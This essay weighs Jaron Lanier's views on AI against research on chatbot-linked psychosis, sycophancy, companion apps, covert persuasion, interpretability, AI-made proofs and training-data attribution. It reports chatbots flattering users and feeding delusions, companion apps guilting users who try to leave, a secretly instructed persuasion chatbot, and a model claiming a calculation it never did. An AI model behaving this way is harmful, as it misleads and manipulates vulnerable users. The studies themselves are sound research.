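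Medical records give a better idea of how common such cases are. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University's medical centre in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 people, about one in 7,700, with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose symptoms had got worse with chatbot use. In 18 of them, the chatbot had apparently amplified existing symptoms. In six, the AI had become the subject of the delusion. Only three seemed to have been healthy before.

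Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the psychotic patients in the same records who had used chatbots without trouble. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. Alternatively, doctors may ask more questions about a first episode and so write down more about chatbots.

In a similar search, a Danish team screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and identified 38 whom chatbots seemed to have harmed, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* adds that 126 patients had notes mentioning chatbots, and that the most common harm was worse delusions, in 11 patients. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the research, says there are many more cases than these, because staff only recorded what they happened to hear about. He also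 says the study does not prove that chatbots caused the harm. Some patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, such as trying to understand their symptoms.

### Half a million users a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% explicitly indicate that they may be planning suicide, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently given the number of weekly users as 800 million. The percentages therefore correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning and 1.2 million with signs of heavy attachment. Some people belong to more than one group.

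These figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so 800 million people chosen at random would include more than 2.5 million people with the condition. Many of them use chatbots for the same reasons as everyone else. To detect an effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, and OpenAI's figures contain no such comparison.

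Many of the 560,000 may not be ill, as OpenAI warns in a footnote. Suppose that 100 people in a million have an illness, and that a very accurate test catches all of them but wrongly flags one healthy person in every thousand. It will flag the 100 who are ill and about 1,000 who are not, so about ten out of eleven alarms will be false.

Bergson and colleagues say that their rate of 0.013% converges with OpenAI's estimates. It is hard to see how, because they counted patients over more than three years, whereas OpenAI counted users in a single week and, separately, messages.

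The direction of cause is also uncertain. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those whose answers suggested a raised risk of psychosis were no more likely than the others to have tried a chatbot. But among people who had tried one, 22% of the higher-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest, and the higher-risk group more often thought of it as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. Because the survey was done at a single point in time, it can't show whether heavy use harms these people or whether people who already feel frightened and alone turn to chatbots for someone to talk to.

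Often several causes are present at once. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s who had an episode set off by drugs, and whose chatbot backed up his delusions and contradicted his doctors. Machines also featured in delusions long before chatbots did. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper about patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed.

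Still, a chatbot can reply, which the imaginary machine could not. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability combines with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) gives a mathematical model of how delusions could develop even in someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence. The user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot agrees because the user mentioned it, and the user counts the agreement as independent evidence. In the model, forcing the chatbot to say only true things reduces the spiral but doesn't end it, because the chatbot can still select which truths to mention.

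OpenAI reports that an update to its GPT-5 model cut unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. But *DelusionEval* (2026) fed newer chatbots long stretches of conversation from 18 people who had been through delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways linked to the spirals. Both findings can be true if the problem has become less common but hasn't disappeared.

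It is reasonable to believe that chatbots make some people's delusions worse, and that a few of those people would otherwise have stayed well. The mechanism is plausible and the transcripts are alarming. But recorded cases are rare, and most involve people who were already ill or becoming ill.

### Does flattery spoil ordinary judgement?

Lanier's fear of a general decline would be much more convincing if sycophancy affected everyone the way it seems to affect people with delusions, only more mildly. Two large experiments give conflicting evidence on whether it does.

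*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first shows that AI models flatter their users. Given descriptions of things people had done, 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. Some of the descriptions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

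Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the more realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one adjusted not to flatter. Those who got the flattering one scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they thought they were, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

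*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports more reassuring results from an experiment with 1,500 people. Each was given a selection from 30 standard decision tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments and forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one told to flatter more, and some to no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it.

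The gap between stingy and generous people shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to just above 58% of it. If flattery pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, the gap should have widened, as 82% of 249 surveyed researchers had expected. Even the extra flattering version did not widen it compared with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think people get useful information from the advice and allow for the flattery, as they might with a salesman.

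The two results conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with an honest one, but did not test people without one. People who brood alone or complain to a loyal friend may also end up convinced they are right. Conlon and Schwardmann did have a group without a chatbot, but most people have little pride at stake in a stock market forecast. Both teams found that more flattery makes things worse. Flattery probably does the most harm in personal quarrels, where there are few facts to learn and the user's self-respect is involved.

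Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people who used the ordinary chatbot did slightly better on tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. Deferring to a program worsens people's judgment only if the program is worse than they are at the task, and Lanier tends to assume that it is. His case about what happens to skills over time is stronger. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that people who rely on chatbots too much tend to perform worse at thinking tasks and at school. But the poor performance may come first, since struggling students have more reason to rely on a chatbot.

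### Companions and loneliness

Stover quoted a 2023 prediction by Chai Research, which makes a companion app, that half of all people would have an AI best friend within two years. The prediction turned out to be far too high. Moore and colleagues cite a later survey in which 16% of American adults said they had used AI for companionship at all. But in another survey, 52% of American teenagers said they used it for companionship regularly.

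*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Those who used it more for companionship later had less contact with other people and lower well-being. Lanier would expect this, but only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and people may turn to the app because their lives are getting worse.

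Randomised trials avoid this problem, and their results are milder. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the kind of chatbot use assigned to people made no significant difference. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. A month later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

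The same paper mentions an audit of six companion apps. Five of them manipulated users who tried to say goodbye, for example by making them feel guilty or having the character pretend to hold on to them, and this kept people talking longer. These companies are deliberately using the agency framing against their customers, so Lanier's warning about how companies sell chatbots seems entirely justified here.

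The most surprising trial involved people who mostly didn't want a companion. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants in their browsers. Those who gave them up for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the trial ended, though only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. Their mood and general well-being did not change.

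About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly for practical work. Some said that during the two weeks they asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have put to the chatbot. The effect is small, and the participants knew which group they were in, but it is a problem for Lanier's remedy, which is to treat AI as a tool instead of a creature. Most of these people did that, and ChatGPT still seems to have made them a little lonelier, because its usefulness gave them fewer reasons to talk to anyone.

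### Can chatbots manipulate people?

Lanier expects the new AI to be a worse version of social media feeds, and a chatbot that changed its users' opinions without their noticing would fit that description. A clumsy example came in May 2025, when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and sinus treatment.

Chatbots are persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which an AI system or a human tried to persuade people in typed conversations, with 6,923 participants in all. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters could choose the issues and be paid to prepare in advance. They moved people's agreement with a policy by about 8 points out of 100, and the AI moved it by about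 13. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to come from producing more facts and arguments in the time available, not from uncanny insight into people. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Lanier would probably welcome this result, since it makes the machine less mysterious. It also means a chatbot can be very persuasive without anyone mistaking it for a superior mind.

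All these people had agreed to sit through an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people haven't. They built a chatbot service, had 3,160 American voters use it for a month to get used to it, and then divided them into groups at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups used a normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

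Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimated that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The covert campaign's effect could easily be zero, since the margin of error runs from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 in the intended one.

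The covert campaign failed largely because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to the app's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, for every group. This raised the share to 60% in the remaining three weeks. But lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation, because a passing remark in a chat about something else is also a weak form of argument. Even if all of the effect fell on that 60%, it would be about 0.057 standard deviations per person, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

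A feed determines what its users will think about next, whereas a chatbot mostly responds to what they ask. Lanier thinks chatbots give users back a little choice. The digest and the suggested topics show how a company could take that choice away again by attaching something like a feed to the chatbot.

One percentage point could still decide a close election, and Lanier has always said that small changes across a whole population matter. But swinging an election is an old political problem, and it can happen without driving voters insane.

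### Some harmed users or a mad society?

Lanier predicts that whole societies will go mad, and counting harmed individuals can't confirm that. If half a million people each have a different delusion, it is a disaster for them and their families, but they can't act together as people who share a delusion can, for example by electing a government or burning down a neighbour's house. For private delusions to become a collective madness, they would have to spread from person to person or come to many people from the same source.

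The chatbot cases resemble what Lanier described in one way. Each user receives a personal revelation that makes no sense to anyone else, which is almost literally mutual unintelligibility. But if this happened to most people, experiments should show users drifting apart, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that they moved closer together. Hundreds of millions of people now take advice from a handful of similar models, so they may be more at risk of all making the same mistake than of ceasing to understand one another.

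The experiments can't settle this because the longest exposed people to a persuasive chatbot for eight weeks, and Lanier is thinking about decades. A slow change that affected everybody would also leave no unaffected group for comparison, which was his complaint about recommendation systems in 2014. He may be right that such a change would be hard to detect, but that isn't a reason to believe it is happening.

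The last step in Lanier's argument, from madness to extinction, has the least support. People have gone collectively mad many times, in witch hunts and in wars, without dying out. Nuclear weapons make collective madness more dangerous now, and engineered diseases might too. Only a few people can order a nuclear attack, so their sanity matters most. Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a flattering chatbot left ordinary people more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace after a quarrel. Nobody has tested whether the same happens to a head of government in a crisis. If it does, one leader with nuclear weapons and an overly agreeable chatbot could cause the extinction Lanier fears, even if the rest of society stayed sane.

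## Are AI models only mixtures of what people have made?

Lanier's claim that AI is the combined work of people depends partly on how a language model works, though his fears about human madness do not. He has described the technology in terms that others can check.

In a 2023 UnHerd interview, Lanier called programs like GPT "giant mash-ups of human creations". He said that when someone asks for a picture that combines London with another city, the program uses its classifiers for recognising images of each city and mashes the matches together. A program could combine two philosophers in an essay the same way, he said, and the result might be interesting, but it would mean nothing because there is "no fundamental representation inside these things". He argued that nobody can represent an idea because nobody knows what an idea is.

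In his *Guardian* interview the same year, Lanier said it is silly to expect AI to surpass human ability "because it's made of human abilities" (quoted in Nielsen, *Jaron Lanier Interview With The Guardian*). He added that a car goes faster than a human runner, but nobody says the car has become a better runner.

By April 2026, Lanier was presenting the question more as a puzzle. Brown University reports that he described AI as statistics on word order, then asked his audience whether it wasn't surprising that natural language lets such a simple procedure get such results. He suggested that perhaps "there's kind of more going on with natural language than we realize".

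Knowing that engineers train a model by doing statistics on text doesn't tell us what the model contains afterwards. Natural selection depends only on which animals leave more offspring, yet it produced eyes. A model could contain ideas even though engineers can't define an idea, just as dog breeders produced better noses without knowing how smell works.

To test the claim about representation, we can say that a model represents Texas if some identifiable part of its internal activity appears whenever Texas matters to a question, and if replacing that part with the corresponding part for another state changes the answer accordingly. This definition leaves out whether the model experiences anything, which Lanier regards as a matter of faith.

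### Texas, a rabbit and a sum

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a search for such things inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company sold at the time. The researchers first identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced how those features influenced one another as the model produced an answer.

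In one example, the researchers asked a model for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They found that features for Dallas being in Texas became active first, and that these led to a separate feature for Austin being the capital of Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California and left the question unchanged, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had memorised the answer to the whole question from its training data, there would have been no intermediate step to change.

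The researchers also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each time, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active, and the model put the result into the language of the question. Word order can't explain this very well, since the words differ in each language.

In the experiment on rhyme, the researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it". The word "rabbit" was active inside the model before it began the second line, and it wrote a line that led up to that word. This surprised the researchers, who had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which did not rhyme. The model was trained to predict one word at a time, but it had learned to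 prepare for a word several places ahead. This is a limited sort of planning, over one line of verse, and it doesn't show that the model had any aims of its own.

The result most relevant to Lanier's view of AI as human collaboration concerns how a model added 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its output described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. If so, the model's method was not a mash-up of what people had written, even though its explanation was.

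When the researchers asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have calculated it, but they could see no trace of a calculation. Lanier's description fits that answer well. The researchers' method also captures only part of what the model computes, even for a short question, and some of what it shows may be produced by their tools. It took a person several hours to understand the circuits behind a few dozen words. These limits don't invalidate the result of swapping Texas for California, because the researchers predicted what changing the middle step should do and then saw it happen.

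This also suggests an answer to Lanier's question at Brown. People mostly write about things, so a program that has to predict their writing does better if it keeps track of those things. Many sentences involve Dallas, Texas and Austin, and learning how the three are related takes less storage than memorizing every sentence. Lanier is right that language contains a lot, so a model that learns from language can pick up some of what the language is about. His 2023 statement is therefore wrong if "representation" has its ordinary technical meaning. If by "fundamental" he meant the understanding that a conscious person has, no experiment of this kind could refute him, but that claim would give him no reason to expect a model to fail at any particular task.

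### The points on Erdős's grid

A model that represents ideas might still only rearrange ideas from its training data. Mathematics is a good place to look for new ones because specialists know what others have proved and can check new results.

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid. Each point has four others at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because a point three steps across and four steps up is as far away as a point five steps along a row. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts those twelve one unit away, which makes about 6*n* pairs.

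Larger grids contain distances that occur in even more directions, so the number of pairs per point grows without limit, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points could do essentially better, meaning that the number of pairs would never exceed *n* to the power 1 + o(1), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, there are arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI had not built the model specifically for mathematics and was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

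Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shorter version of the proof and nine mathematicians' opinions of it. Number theorists can treat Erdős's grid as a number system, the Gaussian integers, in which each point is a number of the form *a* + *bi* and *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős kept to that system and took larger and larger pieces of it. The AI's proof does roughly the reverse:

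1. It takes a series of more and more complicated number systems, each of which forms a grid in a space with more dimensions than the last.
2. Each of these grids contains an enormous number of elements that have length one in every coordinate.
3. The proof takes the grid points in a region of fixed radius and keeps a single coordinate of each, which gives a set of points on a flat surface.
4. Wherever two grid points differ by one of the length-one elements, the two flat points are exactly one unit apart.

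Sawin explains why people had missed this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one other number system and take larger and larger pieces of it. Every such system gives the same bound that Erdős had, so there is no hint that a series of them would help. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had tried and failed to build a counterexample from number systems. He had thought of letting their complexity grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic".

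Much of this supports Lanier. Number theorists already knew how to build the series of number systems, and others had used such series to design codes and pack spheres. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the nine mathematicians could have found the counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one, but she adds that nobody had a particular reason to.

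On the other hand, Arul Shankar thinks the proof shows models are capable of "original ingenious ideas". Tim Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. People also do a good deal of mathematics by combining known tools in new ways, so if that makes the proof a mash-up, many human proofs are mash-ups too.

The record of the model's reasoning is also evidence against the idea that it simply mixes what people have written. Nearly everyone who wrote about the problem believed Erdős. Gowers had thought about it a little, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove Erdős's claim. A program that only blended existing opinion should have tried to prove Erdős right, but Shankar reports that most of the model's reasoning went into looking for a counterexample.

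### Three points that land on one

The second result is easier to check. A polynomial map takes in some numbers, say *x*, *y* and *z*, and produces new ones by adding and multiplying. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes a tiny region around each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so it can be undone in that neighbourhood. The Jacobian conjecture, which took its current form in 1939, was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one everywhere.

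According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the Chicago mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested the problem to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard. Alpöge set Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to work on it during the World Cup final on 19 July 2026, then posted a counterexample in three dimensions on social media.

The map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). The third number it produces is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*, which is zero in each case. For the second point, for example, it is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5. Nobody could tell from the result which of the three points went in, so no map can undo this one, even though its determinant is −2 everywhere.

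Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, discussed the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog *What's new*. He called the verification extremely quick, but the formula looked to him like "a massive miracle". For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel at once, but the three polynomials in the map have only 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in total. Tao therefore thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a formula.

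He then showed how a person might have arrived at it. A cubic expression such as (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) can be split into one factor and a remaining pair in three ways, depending on which factor one takes out. So the operation that multiplies a single factor by a pair sends three inputs to the same output. But if the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, and one can still tell which factor was separate. One can therefore undo the operation locally but not globally, which is what a counterexample needs. The hard part is to describe the inputs with three ordinary coordinates. Tao showed that this works in one special case, but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

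Nothing in that account would be strange to a mathematician, but specialists had tried for decades without putting it together. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) writes that he had worked on the problem since 1985 and could not see how anyone had found the example. He then worked out a way to reach it using only elementary mathematics. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) extended the construction to every higher dimension, and Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs. Tao noted that the conjecture was still open in two dimensions.

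Some mathematicians were less impressed. Andrew Blumberg said the counterexample mostly shows that there are a lot of polynomials. In May, Gowers had been relieved that OpenAI's model had disproved Erdős's conjecture rather than proved it, since he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. But he also bet that AI would soon solve problems that are harder to explain away. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, in 17 million lines of computer-checked code.

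Lanier has made no widely reported comment on any of this, but his lecture at Brown four weeks before the Erdős result suggests what he would say. He said there that AI could well lead to new scientific theories, but that any such insight would rest on real work by real people.

### Learning from attempts

Reinforcement learning further weakens the idea of a mash-up, because the model learns from its own attempts rather than from solutions people wrote. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in a thousand tries. If engineers run it 10,000 times, a checking program will pick out about ten correct solutions to train on. After training, the model might succeed once in ten tries and occasionally solve harder problems that it used to fail every time. Engineers can then train it on those solutions too.

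The checking program doesn't contain the solutions either. For example, a program can check whether a list is in alphabetical order without containing a method for sorting it.

In his contribution to Alon and colleagues, Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest string of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Without the hints, an expert could still try every combination. Ten yes-or-no hints make 1,024 combinations, which a computer can get through, but forty make about a trillion. Gowers guesses that the disproof of Erdős's conjecture needed only a short string, beginning with "Look for a counterexample". So a model could get a long way with what people have written, many attempts and some way to recognise success.

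The clearest case of learning without human examples is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself. It had the rules but no human games, and it beat one of the strongest chess programs in the world. AlphaZero is not a language model, and Lanier was talking about large models like GPT. But it shows that a program can acquire an ability well beyond any person's without learning it from people.

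Language models do start from human text, and they need it because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. A model that never succeeds learns nothing. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can mark the answer. Nobody has a program that can tell whether a condolence letter is good, so training still relies on people's preferences to score it. Lanier's description fits AI-written condolence letters much better than AI chess. It isn't clear how much each stage of training contributed to the Erdős and Jacobian results.

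### What people still supply

The best reply on Lanier's side is that people supplied almost everything around these discoveries. Erdős posed his problem and offered $500 for the answer, and Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge. People invented polynomials and number systems, and they wrote the proof checkers, such as Isabelle, which Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. OpenAI itself writes that people choose the problems that matter and interpret the results. People also improved the model's proof, which used many prime numbers in a delicate balance. Sawin saw that one prime was enough.

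Lanier could also point out that these people are hard to see. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that the Erdős paper lists OpenAI as its only author, although one researcher ran the model and two others checked the proof. Wood complains that the paper does not properly cite earlier work with closely related ideas. If a human author left out such work, she writes, colleagues would assume the author did not know of it, but the model was in some sense familiar with all of it. Victor Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, whose papers the model probably drew on, expected an AI company to get headlines from their work. Lanier has made the same complaint on behalf of translators since 2014.

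This is a good argument about credit, but it doesn't show that the models only mix what people have made, since human mathematicians inherit their problems, concepts and methods too. The human part can also be quite small. Anthropic reports that a version of Claude produced an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, the function behind the Riemann hypothesis, in two sessions, writing 31 million tokens, or pieces of words. The employee who prompted it was not a mathematician.

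Another defence is that the models have not really done mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people must be able to share and understand a proof, and that it should give them insight. By that standard the Riemann hypothesis is still without a proof, because hardly anyone can read the code. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge published no explanation in ordinary language. The defence is weaker for the two earlier results, because Shankar called the Erdős proof very "human" and Tao explained the Jacobian counterexample within two days. Even if the code doesn't count as a proof by this standard, it establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which nobody had done before.

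### Three meanings of "made of people"

When Lanier says that AI is made of people, he may mean that its data came from people, that its abilities can't exceed theirs, or that people are responsible for it.

The claim about data is largely true. A language model first learns from writing that came mostly from people, and without that writing there would have been no Erdős proof. But models now also learn from attempts they generated themselves. Even while a model is learning from the original writing, training can produce methods that nobody wrote down, as it seems to have done for addition.

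The claim about ability is false. Something made of human abilities can do what no single human can, just as people together can build an airliner that none of them could build alone. Lanier should find this easy to accept. He told his audience at Brown that AI is a form of cooperation "even more glorious" than an alien angel, and people cooperate largely to do what they can't do alone. He might reply that no machine has yet surpassed all of humanity working together. Wood's opinion of the Erdős proof partly supports this, but the reply is nearly impossible to test, because one can always say that people would eventually have reached the same result.

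His comparison with the car also counts against him. He is right that a car has not become a better runner, just as a model that finds a proof has not become a better mathematician in every sense that people care about. But anyone crossing the road still has to allow for the car's speed, and people likewise have to allow for what a model can do.

People are responsible for what AI systems do, but not because of where the data came from. AlphaZero learned from no human games, and DeepMind was still responsible for it. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna supplied ideas that the Erdős proof probably used, but nobody would have blamed them if the proof had been wrong. The people who contribute to a model are mostly not the ones who should answer for it, and the phrase "made of people" obscures this difference. Lanier himself blames Boeing, not its engineers' teachers, for the 737 Max crashes.

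## Can a model's output be traced to the people behind it?

Lanier wants companies to name the people whose work trained a model, even though those people may not be responsible for what it does. In *Will AI kill our creativity or enhance it?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Inner Cosmos with the neuroscientist David Eagleman, he imagined asking ChatGPT for a Christmas card. The program would list the card's top twelve sources, and the user could ask it to replace one with another. The list would come from what UCTV calls a provenance calculation, which would work out the relative influence of specific inputs on a result.

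Lanier expects this calculation to open the black box, a system whose inner workings nobody can follow. In his *New Yorker* essay, as quoted by NAB Amplify, he wrote of the people behind a model's output that "the way to open the black box is to reveal them". He told UnHerd that when a chatbot gets weird with someone, the explanation should be that it was parodying a soap opera or fan fiction. In a more serious example he gave Eagleman, someone who wants to build a bomb disguises the request as a question about a cake. The disguise fails if the main sources for the answer include a document about bombs. Lanier called this an "x-ray into intent". In USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, he adds that engineers could find ways to turn off the influence of malicious or incompetent sources.

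Researchers already work on this problem, which they call *training-data attribution*, by estimating which training examples contributed to a given output. The definition of "contributed" varies between methods.

### Searching for the same words

The simplest method is to search the training data for the output's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, offers to the public. Ai2 publishes the training data of its OLMo models, while most companies do not publish theirs. The training data of the largest model the system covers contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

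Ai2 first sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, so that a computer can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. When the model has written a reply, OLMoTrace does the following:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the reply that occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the few that are least likely to match by chance, because they are long or contain rare words.
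3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well their vocabulary fits the whole conversation.

OLMoTrace takes about 4.5 seconds to process a reply of about 450 tokens on a computer without graphics chips. When a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched the words "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. This is very close to the sort of explanation Lanier described to UnHerd.

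Liu and colleagues warn, however, that a match does not show that the document caused the output. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found ten documents with the same words. The model would probably have stated the fact even if any one of them had been missing from its training data.

Exact matching also fails when the words change. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. It did well on passages of seven tokens. On passages longer than fifteen, it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a rival method on a score of how high the true source ranked, because each new name breaks the match. Similarly, if a model retold a novelist's plot in new words, the novelist would not appear on the list, but someone who had once used a stock phrase from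 the retelling might.

### Retraining without a document

Engineers can test whether a document affected a model's output by training the model again without it and comparing the two versions. This method, called leave-one-out retraining, is the most direct test of cause, but it takes far too long for a large model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how small language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours on H100 chips to train 275 of them, typically 23 hours each. Even if OLMo, a much bigger model, took only 23 hours to retrain, doing so once for each of its 3.2 billion documents would take a single chip more than eight million years.

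Money would not solve the whole problem. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the documents, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. Removing one document can easily change the model less than those random choices do.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the result of leave-one-out retraining without doing any. It comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to modern machine learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

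*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training document, *z*′ is the output to explain, and *L* is the penalty used in training, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. The terms do the following:

- ∇*L*(*z*), the gradient for the document, lists how much the penalty on that document would change if each of the model's adjustable numbers went up slightly. It shows which numbers the document pulls on, and in which direction.
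- ∇*L*(*z*′) is the same list for the output. The raised T means that one multiplies the lists together entry by entry and adds up the results, so the score is high when the document and the output pull the same way.
- *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average penalty over all the training data rises as the numbers move away from their final values. Multiplying by its inverse, *H*⁻¹, allows for how firmly the rest of the data holds each number in place. If a thousand other documents hold a number where it is, removing one more hardly moves it.

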